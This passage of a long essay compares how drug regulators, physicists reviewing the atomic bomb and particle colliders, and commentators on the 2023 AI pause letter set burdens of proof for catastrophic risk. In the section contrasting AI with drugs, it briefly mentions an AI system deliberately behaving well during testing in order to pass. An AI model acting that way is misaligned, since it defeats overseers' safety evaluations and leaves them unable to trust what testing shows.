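The simplest version of this reasoning is the threshold from the discussion of Miles's argument, with *B* as the benefit if a product is safe and *p* as the probability that it isn't. If *L* is the loss from an unsafe product and refusal counts as zero, release is worthwhile only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent.

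Now suppose that 5 per cent of new products are unsafe, and that an unsafe product passes a test 20 per cent of the time and a safe one 95 per cent of the time. Of 10,000 products, 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. After one test, 100 unsafe and 9,025 safe products have passed, so the chance that a product which has passed is unsafe is 100/9,125, or 1.1 per cent. This is just above the threshold, so the regulator should still refuse. A second, independent test leaves 20 unsafe products and about 8,574 safe ones. The chance is now 0.23 per cent, and the regulator can approve.

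The table shows the effect of requiring products to pass more tests of this kind. The last column adds up the benefits and losses from all the products released.

| Tests required | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Chance that an approved product is unsafe | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 5% | −400,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 475 | 1.1% | −8,750 |
| 2 | 20 | 926 | 0.23% | 65,938 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,355 | 0.05% | 77,491 |
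| 4 | 1 | 1,762 | 0.01% | 76,586 |

The third test is worth having, but the fourth isn't, even if it costs nothing to run. The fourth prevents about three more wrong approvals but causes 407 more wrong refusals. So a regulator can be too strict even when a wrong approval does 99 times as much damage as a wrong refusal.

The calculation also depends heavily on the tests being independent. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first, the unsafe products that passed once will pass again, and the chance stays at about 1.1 per cent however many times the regulator repeats the test. Engineers had this problem when they tested Apollo 6's fuel line on the ground, because every test in air hid the same fault.

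### Waiting for more evidence

The rule compares releasing a product now with never releasing it, but a regulator can usually also wait and learn more. Suppose a product has a 0.5 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is half the threshold. Releasing it now is worth 5 on average. Testing it once more and releasing it only if it passes is worth about 8.5, because the test would catch most of the remaining danger. The regulator should therefore wait, even though the rule allows release.

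Waiting also has drawbacks, since patients may die and competitors may catch up. In this example, the extra test is worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about a third of the benefit. That could easily happen with a vaccine during an epidemic, but is less likely with a slightly better headache pill.

Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be permanent, because a regulator can later approve a product it refused but can't undo a death. If officials can withdraw a product quickly, *L* is smaller and the case for releasing it to a few people first is stronger. Drug trials use small groups partly for this reason, and AI developers make a similar case for releasing their models in steps. A staged release works only if the first few users can't trigger the worst outcome.

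### A loss of unknown size

Montazerhodjat and Lo could put numbers on both errors because health researchers already had an accepted way to add up death and disability. Each error in their model also affects a limited number of patients. People who disagree about AI have no agreed figure for *L*.

The product that has passed two tests has a 0.23 per cent chance of being unsafe. The regulator should approve it if *L* is 990, but if *L* is 99,990, the threshold drops to 0.01 per cent and the regulator should refuse. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore reach opposite decisions because they assign different values to *L*. For human extinction, their values could differ far more, depending on whether they count people who haven't been born.

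Making *L* infinite doesn't help. The threshold would then be zero, so no evidence could justify release. But refusal might also carry a tiny chance of an infinite loss, for example if the refused AI would have prevented a different catastrophe. The rule would then forbid both choices.

The rule can still show whether somebody's views are consistent. Montazerhodjat and Lo ran their calculation backwards to infer how much weight the FDA implicitly gives to each error, and the same method can be applied to an AI developer. A developer who releases a system that he thinks has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is treating the catastrophe as at most nine times as bad as success would be good. He might reply that a competitor would release something equally dangerous if he held back. That would be a reason to change the value assigned to refusal in the calculation, but he would then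 have to defend his estimate of what the competitor would do.

### How an AI model differs from a drug

The drug laws would suit some AI products quite well. A hospital tool that predicts sepsis has a single purpose, and researchers can compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't. People who want an AI regulator modelled on the FDA, or licences for developers, mostly have general-purpose systems in mind, which are harder to regulate this way.

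A drug company has to show that its product is safe under the conditions on the proposed label. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other illnesses, but the label still defines which patients researchers should study and at what dose. A general-purpose AI model can write letters, plan journeys and attack computer networks, and its users keep finding new uses. A developer could name a few permitted uses, but testing those would reveal little about the others.

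Drug trials also depend on having many separate patients. If a drug harms 3 per cent of patients, a trial of 1,000 people will probably reveal the harm while leaving about 970 of them unharmed. An AI catastrophe that affected everybody could not be confined to a trial group, and it would leave no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can count smaller failures and try to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from them, but they would need a theory of how the two are connected. An AI system might also deliberately behave well during testing in order to pass, which a drug cannot do.

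A drug's composition also stays the same. The company has to describe it in full and show that it can make every batch with the same identity, strength, quality and purity. An AI developer can list every number inside a model, but nobody can yet predict from those numbers everything the model will do. The developer can also change the model's behaviour without altering them, by giving it new instructions or connecting it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application. Requiring one for every change would prevent the developer from repairing a dangerous fault quickly, but if no changes needed one, people might soon be using a system very different from the one the regulator had approved.

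## The first atomic bomb and the particle colliders

Physicists have several times had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the world. They couldn't find out by trial, as a drug company can by testing its product on a few hundred volunteers, because the first failure would have killed everyone. They had to rely on calculation and on what they could observe in space. The people who wanted to run these experiments mostly accepted that they should show the experiments were safe. But they didn't agree in advance how sure they had to be, and they largely chose who would judge the evidence.

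### Setting fire to the air

The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Some of the scientists working on it had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb made nitrogen nuclei fuse and the energy released heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the planet.

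Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked his colleague Emil Konopinski to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another leading physicist there, recalled Konopinski showing that this was "incredibly impossible". Bethe and Teller reportedly did further calculations that reached the same conclusion. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, more than a year after the test, so their report may not exactly match the reasoning people relied on in 1945.

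The report compares how fast fusion would release energy in hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation and lets it escape, so the reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the air loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed that practically every hard collision would cause a reaction. Their stated policy was to exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin became quite thin at the highest temperatures, which they found disquieting. According to their summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much.

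They ended less confidently. They couldn't exclude a "distant" possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

This is still close to what Miles wants from AI developers, which is a technical argument that the catastrophe will not happen. The physicists could produce one because they understood the forces between nuclei well and could work out a worst case. But the work was secret, and the people who checked it were also building the bomb. In October 1945 Teller told a colleague that the first test, in July, had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. James Conant, a senior official of the project, watched the test, and the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that he briefly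 thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner in physics, raised a similar worry in 1946, before a series of tests that was to include an underwater explosion. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but told Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman was objecting to the standard of proof, so better knowledge of nuclear physics would have answered him only if it ruled out the risk altogether. Two physicists came close to ruling it out in 1979. They calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if seawater held about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it does, and that even then the bomb would need to release the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT.

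### Three in a million

Arthur Compton, who had run part of the bomb project, apparently set a limit. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959 and reported that he had decided not to proceed if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. He reportedly said the calculated chance was slightly lower.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found Compton's number hard to explain. He pointed out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing that anyone could use to calculate one. Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

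As far as Kent knew, Compton never publicly corrected the story, so he probably did say something like it. A made-up number is useless as an estimate of the risk, but it shows roughly what risk Compton thought was acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to about 7,000 deaths on average. That might have seemed tolerable in a war that had killed tens of millions. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the fear of a German bomb no longer justified the risk.

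### What a collider might do

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, recounts that people asked whether RHIC could create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that such a machine could make something called a strangelet. Newspapers covered the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

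*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examines three possible disasters. In one, a black hole swallows the Earth. In another, a collision disturbs empty space, which some physicists suspect is not in its lowest possible energy state. A bubble of the lower state would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

They focused mostly on the strangelet. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of smaller particle, up and down quarks. Theorists have speculated that strange matter, which would also contain a third kind, might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would be harmless if positively charged, because it would repel other nuclei. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, and it might keep growing until it consumed the planet.

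For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, and even a tiny lump would have to last long enough to do damage. The lump would also have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. But as the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote at the time, "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough". So the reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

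### Evidence from the Moon

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei like those in a collider. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older machine. These collisions have not destroyed the Moon. If a type of collision has already happened *N* times in nature without a disaster, the chance of a disaster each time is unlikely to be much more than 1/*N*, so a machine that repeats it *n* times adds a risk of at most about *n*/*N*. For the collapse of empty space, Jaffe and colleagues compared 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions with about 10⁴⁷ natural ones whose effects would have reached us, and got an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

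Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect guide to collider safety, however, because a cosmic ray hits something standing still. Whatever it creates flies on at high speed and might break up or pass straight through. A collider's beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest, with more time to do harm. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, tried to address this by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. But a strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second might still do harm inside a collider, even though it would decay long before it reached a star.

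Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, also object to using our own survival as evidence, because anyone who checks whether their planet has survived will find that it has, however often planets are destroyed. The survival of other planets and old stars is better evidence, because people could have lived to see them destroyed. But this doesn't help with a bubble that travels at the speed of light, since nobody could see it coming. The objection therefore applied most strongly to the most impressive figure in the Brookhaven review, 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

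Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth instead. If such bubbles were common, most intelligent observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them, but the Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they derived an upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years. They took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause one. They therefore put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

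Kent disagreed again in a reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that most of the disasters they discussed can't destroy a planet before it exists, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of how common they are. He also noted that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes. They used the Earth's age mainly for the collapse of empty space, where the argument makes more sense because a bubble would also destroy the material from which later planets form.

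### Arguments with a backup

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, went through similar reviews in 2003 and 2008, both commissioned by CERN's management. Four of the five physicists who wrote the second worked in CERN's own theory division, and the fifth was in Moscow. Their paper, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimates that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun.

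People were most worried about black holes. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC can't make any, but some theories with extra dimensions of space allow very small ones. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes give off radiation and evaporate, tiny ones almost at once. No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly, so the reviewers also asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

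Most stable black holes made in a collider would have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes, and the charge would have stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun. Billions would have collected there with no visible effect. If stable black holes were somehow neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars such as white dwarfs would stop them. In the theories where a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, it would also consume those stars quickly, but astronomers can see white dwarfs billions of years old. In the remaining theories, a black hole would take billions of years to harm the Earth.

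This argument is much better than a single calculation because each part covers the case where the previous one fails. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Opponents went to court in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the LHC, but failed. CERN first circulated a beam in September 2008.

### How much risk is too much

The physicists who used the supernova evidence declared RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. A court that is wrong in one case out of a hundred is doing fairly well, but nobody would accept a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent complained that people had hardly discussed how much risk they would accept.

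He suggested testing any published limit on a risk by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to the limit. He then multiplied each limit by the six billion people alive at the time. The table applies his method to the published limits for ten years of running RHIC.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk | Average number of deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
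| Supernovae, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, middle assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

If the collider had been certain to kill 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak, no government would have allowed it to run. De Rujula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators routinely do this kind of calculation, and it's hard to see why a large number of possible victims should make it invalid.

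Kent also compared the limits with British rules for burying nuclear waste, which aimed for a yearly risk below one in a million for accidents that might kill about five people. Killing everyone is roughly a billion times as bad, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would lower that limit to 10⁻²² a year.

Some reviewers had evidently misunderstood their own figures. The supernova paper claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the paper's own upper limit on the risk, running it that long would destroy the Earth once on average. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the cause of this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon by now,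 and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. But if the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of escaping. The Moon's survival is therefore much stronger evidence against a high risk than against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is still far too large.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they did "not attempt to decide" what limit would be acceptable. They said their case had to rest on the theoretical arguments, which they considered compelling. Kent did not dispute those arguments and accepted that the true risk might well be zero. He was troubled that, as he understood it, the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and that Brookhaven never sought a new decision. In April 2003 Brookhaven's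 website still directed readers to the original.

Kent considered some replies. One was that RHIC might lead to discoveries that save lives, and that these benefits should count in its favor, but the laboratory had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking. Officials at both laboratories had also discussed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent didn't see why one danger should excuse another that people could easily avoid. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

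He wanted a limit on risk to be agreed before anyone built a risky machine, and he wanted reviewers with no stake in the result. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), also recommended appointing a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the case for safety. Both steps would have been cheap. Waiting might have hurt Brookhaven more, since *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, its European competitor.

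### When the safety argument is wrong

At a conference in Oxford in 2008, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano of CERN mentioned probabilities of disaster smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰. A number like that can be right only if the reasoning behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

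P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is 1 in 10,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

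Nearly all of that comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until it gave 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in ten million. To reduce the total, they would have to make the argument more reliable, or find a reason to think the experiment would be safe even if the argument failed.

Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals examined papers as closely as the top journals do. Retractions miss many errors, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. The supernova argument for RHIC had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would leave a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. RHIC had been running for five years by the time Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection to treating survival as evidence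 of safety.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that had judged the danger to the atmosphere, later made a serious error of this kind. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. Part of the fuel was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons broke it up into material that fed the explosion, and it supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were experts who knew the stakes and understood the basic theory, but they had left one reaction out of their model.

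The predicted yield for Castle Bravo was too low by a factor of between two and four. A safety argument with a wide enough margin could still hold despite an error of that size. It might not hold if the calculations left out a reaction, because nobody knows beforehand how large the effect of something they haven't thought of will be.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, which seems generous, and only 1 in 10,000 such arguments is flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody could claim this without a further argument, so the existing safety report should not be treated as settling the question. Ord's own estimate of the risk at the time was between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, according to a correction to Reason magazine's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance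 of Gotterdammerung*. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths.

Mangano was furious. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he told Ord, who answered that it mattered only for experiments that could end humanity. Ord couldn't name another such experiment when asked. The paper has a better reply. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could. Not dropping the pencil is therefore just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

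However, this reply also suggests why Ord's estimate for the LHC was probably too high. A flaw in a safety argument removes only one reason for thinking the feared event won't happen. The other reasons remain, so the event may still be very unlikely. Several of the safety arguments for RHIC turned out to be flawed, but RHIC was probably safe anyway. For strangelets, which may not even exist, the chance of disaster given a flaw could easily be one in a million. That chance is very hard to estimate, and the overall risk estimate depends on it.

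Relying on several independent arguments reduces the risk of error. If the three arguments about black holes each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. They aren't fully independent, because a big enough mistake in basic physics could undermine more than one, just as a shared blind spot can make several drug tests unreliable.

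The formula also limits what Miles can expect from a safety argument for AI. Suppose a developer argues that a system is 99.999 per cent safe, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed. If a flawed argument meant a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the true risk would be about 1 in 1,000. A 10 per cent chance isn't absurd for AI, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal has a more obvious way to do harm than a particle nobody has ever seen. Developers also have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival, because there haven't been 10²⁸ natural trials of superintelligence.

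### Weak and strong precaution

Glashow, Wilson and Kent all asked for precaution, but people use the term "precautionary principle" to mean different things. The weak form of the principle is that uncertainty does not excuse doing nothing. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says roughly this about serious or irreversible environmental damage, and it requires only measures that are worth their cost. A government can accept the weak form and still expect critics to supply most of the evidence.

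The strong form moves the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, the people who propose an activity have to show that it is safe. Miles's rule is a strong form, but he applies it only to technologies with enormous and unknown effects.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. If a government bans nuclear power because nobody has proved it safe, people may burn more coal, which nobody has proved safe either. Refusing a new drug leaves patients ill. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Not running RHIC also carried some risk because, as Kent conceded, the experiments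 might contribute to a discovery that would save many lives.

This is a strong objection to a general rule, but it is weaker where the dangers on each side are very unequal. Sunstein himself proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments should take even unlikely ones seriously and allow for the fact that losing a whole society is worse than the same number of separate deaths. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, governments may sensibly choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't mean giving up too much.

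Under this version, delaying RHIC for a few years would have been easy to justify if physicists had no idea of the risk. At worst, they would have learned about the early universe later. The 1945 test is a harder case because the alternative was a longer war. AI may be harder still if, as some enthusiasts believe, it could prevent other catastrophes. Both building it and delaying it could then end in disaster, so comparing the worst outcomes wouldn't show which to choose.

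Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, and his co-authors gave a different reason for caution in 2014. They distinguish recoverable harm from ruin, which ends everything. Weighing average losses against average gains makes sense for a gambler who can keep playing, but not for one who could lose everything and have to stop. Small risks of ruin also add up. If each of 10,000 experiments looks attractive by itself but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity, the chance of surviving them all is 37 per cent.

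Taleb and his co-authors therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, and require near-certainty of safety. They apply this rule only where the harm could spread through the whole world. They exempted nuclear power stations, because they thought an accident would stay fairly local, but included genetically modified crops. Many biologists rejected the second judgment because they saw no plausible way for such crops to ruin the planet. So the rule depends on judging which disasters are plausible, and experts disagree about that for AI too. The paper's arithmetic is a good answer to anyone who defends each new AI model by saying that it adds only a little risk to the one before.

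### The freedom to experiment

Max More responded to all this in 2004 with his proactionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. He wants them to count the benefits that others would lose, rely on evidence rather than fear, and deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones. Under this principle, Brookhaven's critics would have lost at once in 1999, because they couldn't show that strangelets existed, let alone that RHIC would make one.

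That would probably have been the right result for RHIC. More's principle works well when people can wait for evidence of harm and then act on it, as they did with electric wiring. But when the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself, people can't tell a known danger from a hypothetical one until it's too late. Physicists following his principle in 1945 would not have needed to calculate whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, even though the calculation took little effort and could have prevented the worst possible mistake.

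Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on how large that risk is. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. A government could meet the duty by making developers prove that their systems are safe, or it might try to meet it by running its own tests or limiting what anyone may build.

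Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. They start from the general agreement that the risk from AI is above zero. But anyone who accepts the formula for flawed arguments would have to say the same about RHIC and the LHC, which governments allowed to run. A court that took this duty seriously would have to decide how large a risk triggers it. Kent had found almost nobody willing to answer that question about the colliders.

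## The 2023 call to pause AI

Kent found hardly anyone who would say how safe a particle collider had to be. In March 2023, thousands of people endorsed a standard for AI, but the standard was less clear than it looked.

### A pause and a condition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause covering every major developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Other AI research could continue. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has collected more than 31,000 signatures.

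The signatories also set a condition with no end date. They said people should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks will be manageable. They wanted this confidence to be well justified, and greater for systems with larger effects. Miles asks only for safety, so the signatories' condition is more demanding. Alexander Graham Bell could have shown in 1876 that his telephone wouldn't injure anyone, but not that its effects would be positive. The signatories also didn't specify whose confidence counts, though they didn't want "unelected tech leaders" to decide.

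During the pause, AI companies and independent experts were supposed to agree on safety rules, which outside experts would check that companies followed. The rules were meant to ensure that any system built under them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Some physicists had claimed that RHIC was safe by the same standard, which is just as weak here. In a note, the signatories cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a precedent. Those principles are weaker still, because they rule out only an "unreasonable safety risk". A ladder would meet the OECD standard because its risk is reasonable, but it would fail the signatories' standard because nobody could claim beyond reasonable doubt that no one will ever fall off it.

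A six-month pause can end even if nobody has learned anything, while the letter's condition might never be met. Someone who wanted a little time to think could therefore sign the same letter as someone who wanted to stop for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that spring, also set a condition without a date when he told The New York Times that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

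In *AI #6*, an issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz (2023) reported a YouGov poll in which 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause and 13 per cent opposed it. He thought the real support was lower, because the pollsters first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. No leading developer announced a pause.

### Would you board the plane?

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case against stopping in an essay first published the same month on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) agrees with Miles that nobody knows what AI will do, but he thinks this is normal for a major invention. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution, or that Lenin and Hitler would use the printing press to spread their ideas, and people today would still choose to have the press.

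He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific forecast as unlikely, including the forecast that AI will kill everyone. He also thinks long arguments about AI make people too gloomy. Destroying things is easier than creating them, he argues, so it is much easier to describe how the world might end than how a new and complicated society would hold together.

Cowen then imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, which is close to Miles's question about the Saturn V. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have had decades of safety without radical technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever they decide about AI, so their choice is whether the upheaval comes with AI's benefits. He added that waiting might let China build the most powerful systems first, and that he saw no real prospect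 of an international agreement. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it.

Cowen makes two arguments in the essay. The first is that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. If that is true, it counts equally against confident predictions of doom and against his own predictions that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that countries won't cooperate. The second is that stopping isn't possible. His practical conclusion depends on this political claim, which someone could accept while thinking AI extremely dangerous.

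### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, and argued that nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

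Alexander couldn't tell exactly what Cowen's argument was, so he tried three versions. Perhaps Cowen meant that inventions rarely kill everyone. None of about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander could also count about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. The second count is doubtful as prehistory, since a species can disappear by gradually changing into its successor, but Alexander used it only to show that the answer depends on which events one counts.

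Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is just one of many possible outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, so someone could list a hundred possibilities and give each a 1 per cent chance. The estimated probability of being killed would then fall every time somebody thought of another harmless reason. Belrose and Pope found the same mistake in counting arguments for AI doom.

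The last version was that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compared this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when, as he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied the question. He thought people should make their best guess instead, and his own was a 33 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. He also claimed that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That is hard to defend after his criticism of the list of a hundred outcomes, because dividing the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" is just as arbitrary.

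Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling this a "gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is going ahead anyway. Chatbots were already popular and cheap to run, several institutions had them, and he saw little panic in Washington. The open letter had listed human cloning among the technologies that society had paused. Cowen replied that ordinary people find cloning disgusting but don't feel that way about chatbots. He also argued that nobody can do much more to make AI safe until they have seen more of it.

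Cowen also complained that Alexander had overlooked Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's idea that in some situations people can't sensibly assign probabilities. If AI is one of those situations, Alexander's 33 per cent is spurious, but it doesn't follow that people should go ahead. The rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad favours waiting, unless waiting could end just as badly. Cowen thinks it could, which is why China matters so much to his argument.

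Alexander answered in a comment that whether AI is dangerous and whether anyone can stop it are separate questions. He compared AI to climate change, saying that if China won't stop burning coal, that is a serious problem but not a reason to give up on the climate. Mowshowitz, who summarised the exchange, thought the world had been lucky that solar and wind power became cheap enough to compete, and that it might not be as lucky with AI.

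Alexander showed that ignorance isn't evidence of safety, but Cowen showed that ignorance alone can't justify stopping a technology, since the same reasoning would have stopped printing. Alexander's starship example is less useful for answering Cowen's point. The starship is coming whatever anyone decides, much as Cowen says AI is, so the example is a reason to worry but doesn't settle whether to stop building anything.

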